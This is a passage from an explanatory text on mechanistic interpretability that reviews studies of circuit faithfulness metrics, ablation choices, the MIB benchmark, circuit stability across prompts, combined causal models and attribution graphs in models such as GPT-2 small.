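Real circuits have this problem. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the best-known IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found in the language model GPT-2 small. Its published score, calculated by averaging across prompts before dividing, was 87%. On individual prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Dividing for each prompt before averaging gave a substantially higher overall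 score. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit with such a spread is at least partly optimised to balance very high scores against very low ones.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the extreme outliers usually occur where the model's own effect is close to zero. Dividing by such a small effect can produce a large percentage error even when the circuit closely matches the model. If the model's preference shifts by 0.001 and the circuit's by 0.021, the two differ by only 0.02, but the error is 2,000% of the effect. Wu and colleagues also found that the gap before division tended to be smaller on prompts where the model's effect was small.

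They therefore recommend averaging first, which gives little weight to prompts with tiny effects. That deals with the outliers, but it also lets errors cancel, so the 150/50 circuit would get a perfect score. A better formula would keep the weighting and prevent the cancellation:

total error = Σ |circuit's effect − model's effect| / Σ |model's effect|

For the 150/50 circuit, this gives 50%.

As with other explanations, matching the model on a single prompt is weak evidence for a circuit. In one case, Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 31 edges with an error of 27%. Adding more edges, which should bring the circuit closer to the model, raised the error to about 8,000%.

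### How the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues list six choices that an evaluator makes when ablating, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to put in their place, and at which words. The seven earlier studies they reviewed had all made different combinations of choices. Changing one choice at a time for the IOI circuit had these effects:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. With edges ablated except at the words the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%.
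- Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of an average over many prompts, lowered it.
- Ablating at every word, instead of leaving the circuit's own words alone, lowered it.
- Using more prompts to calculate the average activation raised it.

The first result, a median far above 100%, raises the most doubt about the original circuit because it comes from the setting that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. They described the circuit as a set of edges at particular words, although they tested nodes.

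Some of these choices correspond to different questions about the model. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". Researchers had compiled it from a known program, so its correct circuit should be clear. One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. The circuit doesn't need this edge if its activation is replaced with one from another text, which changes nothing, but does need it if the activation is replaced with zero, which destroys the position information. An earlier study had used zeros to define the correct circuit, and three automatic methods had failed to recover it. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues defined it with the same replacement that the methods used.

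Attributions depend on the choice of comparison inputs in the same way. But some differences in scores don't come from asking different questions. For example, the size of the sample used to calculate an average activation only affects how accurate that average is.

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues reduce the freedom to choose by fixing a counterfactual for every prompt. They also test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The area under the curve is larger when circuits improve performance on the task. The area between the curve and 100%, called the circuit-model distance, is larger when circuits do either worse or better than the model. But this distance takes the absolute difference from 100% only after each circuit has an overall score. If that score is an average over prompts, a method whose circuits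 all had the 150/50 pattern would still get a perfect distance of 0.

The benchmark also includes a network trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. For some methods, the table gives the distance on GPT-2 small and a score for how well the method ranked the known circuit's edges above the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge. EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps between the two prompts, much like Integrated Gradients.

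| Method | Distance on GPT-2 small (low is good) | Known circuit (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Ablating each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG did best on average over the benchmark's models and tasks. Counterfactual activations gave much better distances than average activations, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because the test uses counterfactual activations. That advantage disappeared on the known circuit. Ablating each edge separately had the best distance on GPT-2 small but was worse than random at finding the known circuit. This is only one small network, and the method used fewer prompts because it is slow, but the result suggests that a low distance doesn't prove a method found the right parts.

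### How much circuits vary with the prompts

A method can also return a different circuit for each new sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) first measured the exact effect of ablating each edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

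An exact effect can vary between prompts without being an error, although Méloux and colleagues describe the first result as a fundamental instability. In the program v + ReLU(u − v), with u and v evenly distributed between 0 and 1, ablating the ReLU unit lowers the output by 0.17 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24, or 1.4 times the mean. This variation involves no noise; the unit does nothing on half of the inputs. Only the extra variation that EAP adds comes from the method.

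Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and used EAP-IG to find a circuit each time. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks, so two circuits of equal size with that overlap would share about 72% of their edges. It was about 0.8 with newly generated or paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8 under resampling.

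Changing the method's settings could matter more. One task was to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1332 to the year 13" with a later year. For a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges. The circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts respectively, so two circuits can be about equally accurate and have little in common. The evidence from IOI is weaker because all the circuits for this model gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and we can learn little about the model's mechanism from low overlap between circuits that don't work.

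Better estimates remove some of the variation. Wu and colleagues adjusted EAP-IG to weight each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step. When they resampled the prompts, their method's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did and were similarly faithful.

A more drastic remedy is to drop the parts whose effects vary. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, lists this and combining several methods among the most effective strategies. Dropping these parts makes sense when the variation is noise, but the same filter could also remove the ReLU unit from the program for max(u, v), and the remaining program would be wrong whenever u is larger.

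### One circuit or several?

Averaging over prompts assumes that the model handles them all in the same way. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks to test what happens when it doesn't. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B using EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges.

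| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is at least as faithful on each task as the circuit made for that task. But it is mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits: 28% of its edges appear in both, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on every kind of prompt therefore doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism.

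A circuit found on one variant of a task can fail on another variant of the same task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as IOI with two people and IOI with three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

When one circuit works on both kinds of input and the other works on only one, the model may or may not have separate mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues recognise. In the program for max(u, v), the direct connection is a complete circuit for inputs where v is larger, while inputs where u is larger also need the ReLU unit. The circuit with the ReLU unit works on both kinds of input and the direct connection alone doesn't, but both circuits are parts of one short program. The evidence for separate mechanisms is stronger when each circuit fails on the other's inputs.

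Wu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue a sentence with a singular or plural verb. They computed a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence's template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They then tested a circuit from the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the prompt "The teachers the parent". The full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, and the second prompt's own circuit gave it a probability 0.07 higher. The circuit from the first prompt gave the wrong form a probability 0.22 higher than the correct one.

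They conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, since a task has countless templates. That goes further than the evidence, because many templates could still share a small number of circuits. Rai and colleagues take a more practical approach. They group prompts by their patterns of edge scores, then find a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, and report that the circuits are faithful to different sets of prompts.

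### Combining several causal models

A circuit lists parts of a network but does not necessarily describe what they compute. A causal model, in this field, is a simple algorithm whose intermediate steps researchers try to match to a network's activations. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) propose using several such models, each for some of the inputs.

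They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it did perfectly on all 1,000 possible inputs. Each hypothesis concerned what a given layer has worked out so far. It might still hold the three numbers separately, for instance, or it might have added the first two. To test the second hypothesis, they used interchange interventions:

1. Run the network on one input, such as 1 + 2 + 3.
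2. Replace the activations that supposedly hold the sum of the first two numbers with those from another input, such as 4 + 5 + 6.
3. Check whether the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

The accuracy of a hypothesis is the share of interventions whose results it predicts correctly. Up to layer 4, the network represented the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it represented only their total. In the layers between, every informative hypothesis was only partly accurate.

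Pîslar and colleagues then looked for the inputs on which each hypothesis worked. For each hypothesis, they ranked the inputs by how well interventions between them and other inputs succeeded, then added inputs in that order while the average accuracy stayed above a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest set to its hypothesis and repeated the process with the remaining inputs. They assigned any inputs still left to a trivial model, which describes the network only as computing the total. This model is always accurate but reveals nothing about intermediate steps. Coverage, which they call strength, is the share of inputs assigned to the other models.

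Raising the required accuracy lowers coverage. In layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than single models at thresholds of 90% to 100%, but there was no difference at 80%. A second experiment used 64 logical expressions made of "and", "or" and "not". With perfect accuracy required, single models covered half of the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, every model covered all the inputs.

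The procedure starts with the best single model's inputs and adds more, so some gain in coverage is built in, and a combination can't cover less than its best member. It produces a list of inputs for each model. A rule such as "the first number is at most 3" would be easier to understand and test. Accuracy within each set is measured with interventions between inputs in that set, so it doesn't show what happens when activations are moved from one set to another.

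A good combination of models does not prove that the network uses different algorithms for different inputs. Some of the models describe different stages of the same addition, so the network may just be further along on some inputs than on others by layer 7. For max(u, v), the two models "the output is u" and "the output is v" would together cover every input perfectly if each had its own region, even though the program computes both cases with the same formula.

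### Graphs for one prompt and connections for all

Explaining one prompt at a time avoids having to group prompts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) build attribution graphs, which trace the steps of a language model's computation on a chosen prompt. They first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of features that are easier to interpret than the original neurons. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* then computes the direct effect of every active feature on each later feature and on the output. Error nodes in the graph represent what the replacement fails to reproduce.

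To make these effects simple to calculate, the method fixes the attention pattern at its values for that prompt. The effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. Where the connection doesn't pass through attention, that weight comes almost entirely from the network's parameters, so one could try to read the weights directly to get a map that holds for all prompts.

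A weight describes what a feature would do if it were active. The ReLU unit in the program for max(u, v) has a weight of 1 to the output on every input, even where it contributes nothing. In a large network, two features could have a strong connection and never be active on the same text. Multiplying each weight by the feature's average activation would remove such connections, but the averages could again be wrong for single inputs. The ReLU unit's average contribution of 0.17 is wrong for the half of inputs where the unit is off. The graph for one prompt and the table of weights therefore give different information, and neither can replace the other.

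An attribution graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it also doesn't explain why the model attended to those words. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) address this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They split the weights that control each attention head into directions that are the same for every prompt. For a particular prompt, they then find which earlier parts of the network write into those directions strongly enough that removing their signals would make the head stop attending to a given word.

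On IOI, the resulting circuits formed clusters that depended mainly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller differences in wording in Pythia-160M. When Franco and colleagues compared prompts in four languages, the circuits used many of the same components but often sent different signals between them. Whether two prompts have "the same circuit" can therefore depend on whether the comparison covers only the components or also the signals between them.

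### Simplified models on new data

When part of a network is replaced with something easier to interpret, the replacement may match the network on familiar inputs but behave differently on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this with networks trained on balanced brackets and on code completion. They simplified the networks' internal representations, for example by keeping fewer dimensions or grouping similar states. They then compared the simplified and original versions on data like the training set and on data that differed from it systematically.

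The simplified versions were consistently less faithful on the new data. Sometimes they failed on data the original network handled correctly, and sometimes they did better than the original. In the second case, someone relying on the simplified version could conclude that the network had learned a general rule when it had not. A test of accuracy alone would miss this, because the simplified version's answers would be right. The evaluator has to compare them with the original network's answers, including its mistakes.

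An attribution graph describes a replacement model, which is also a simplified version of the original network, so a graph for an unusual prompt needs its own check. One way to check it is to change a feature's value in the original network and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.
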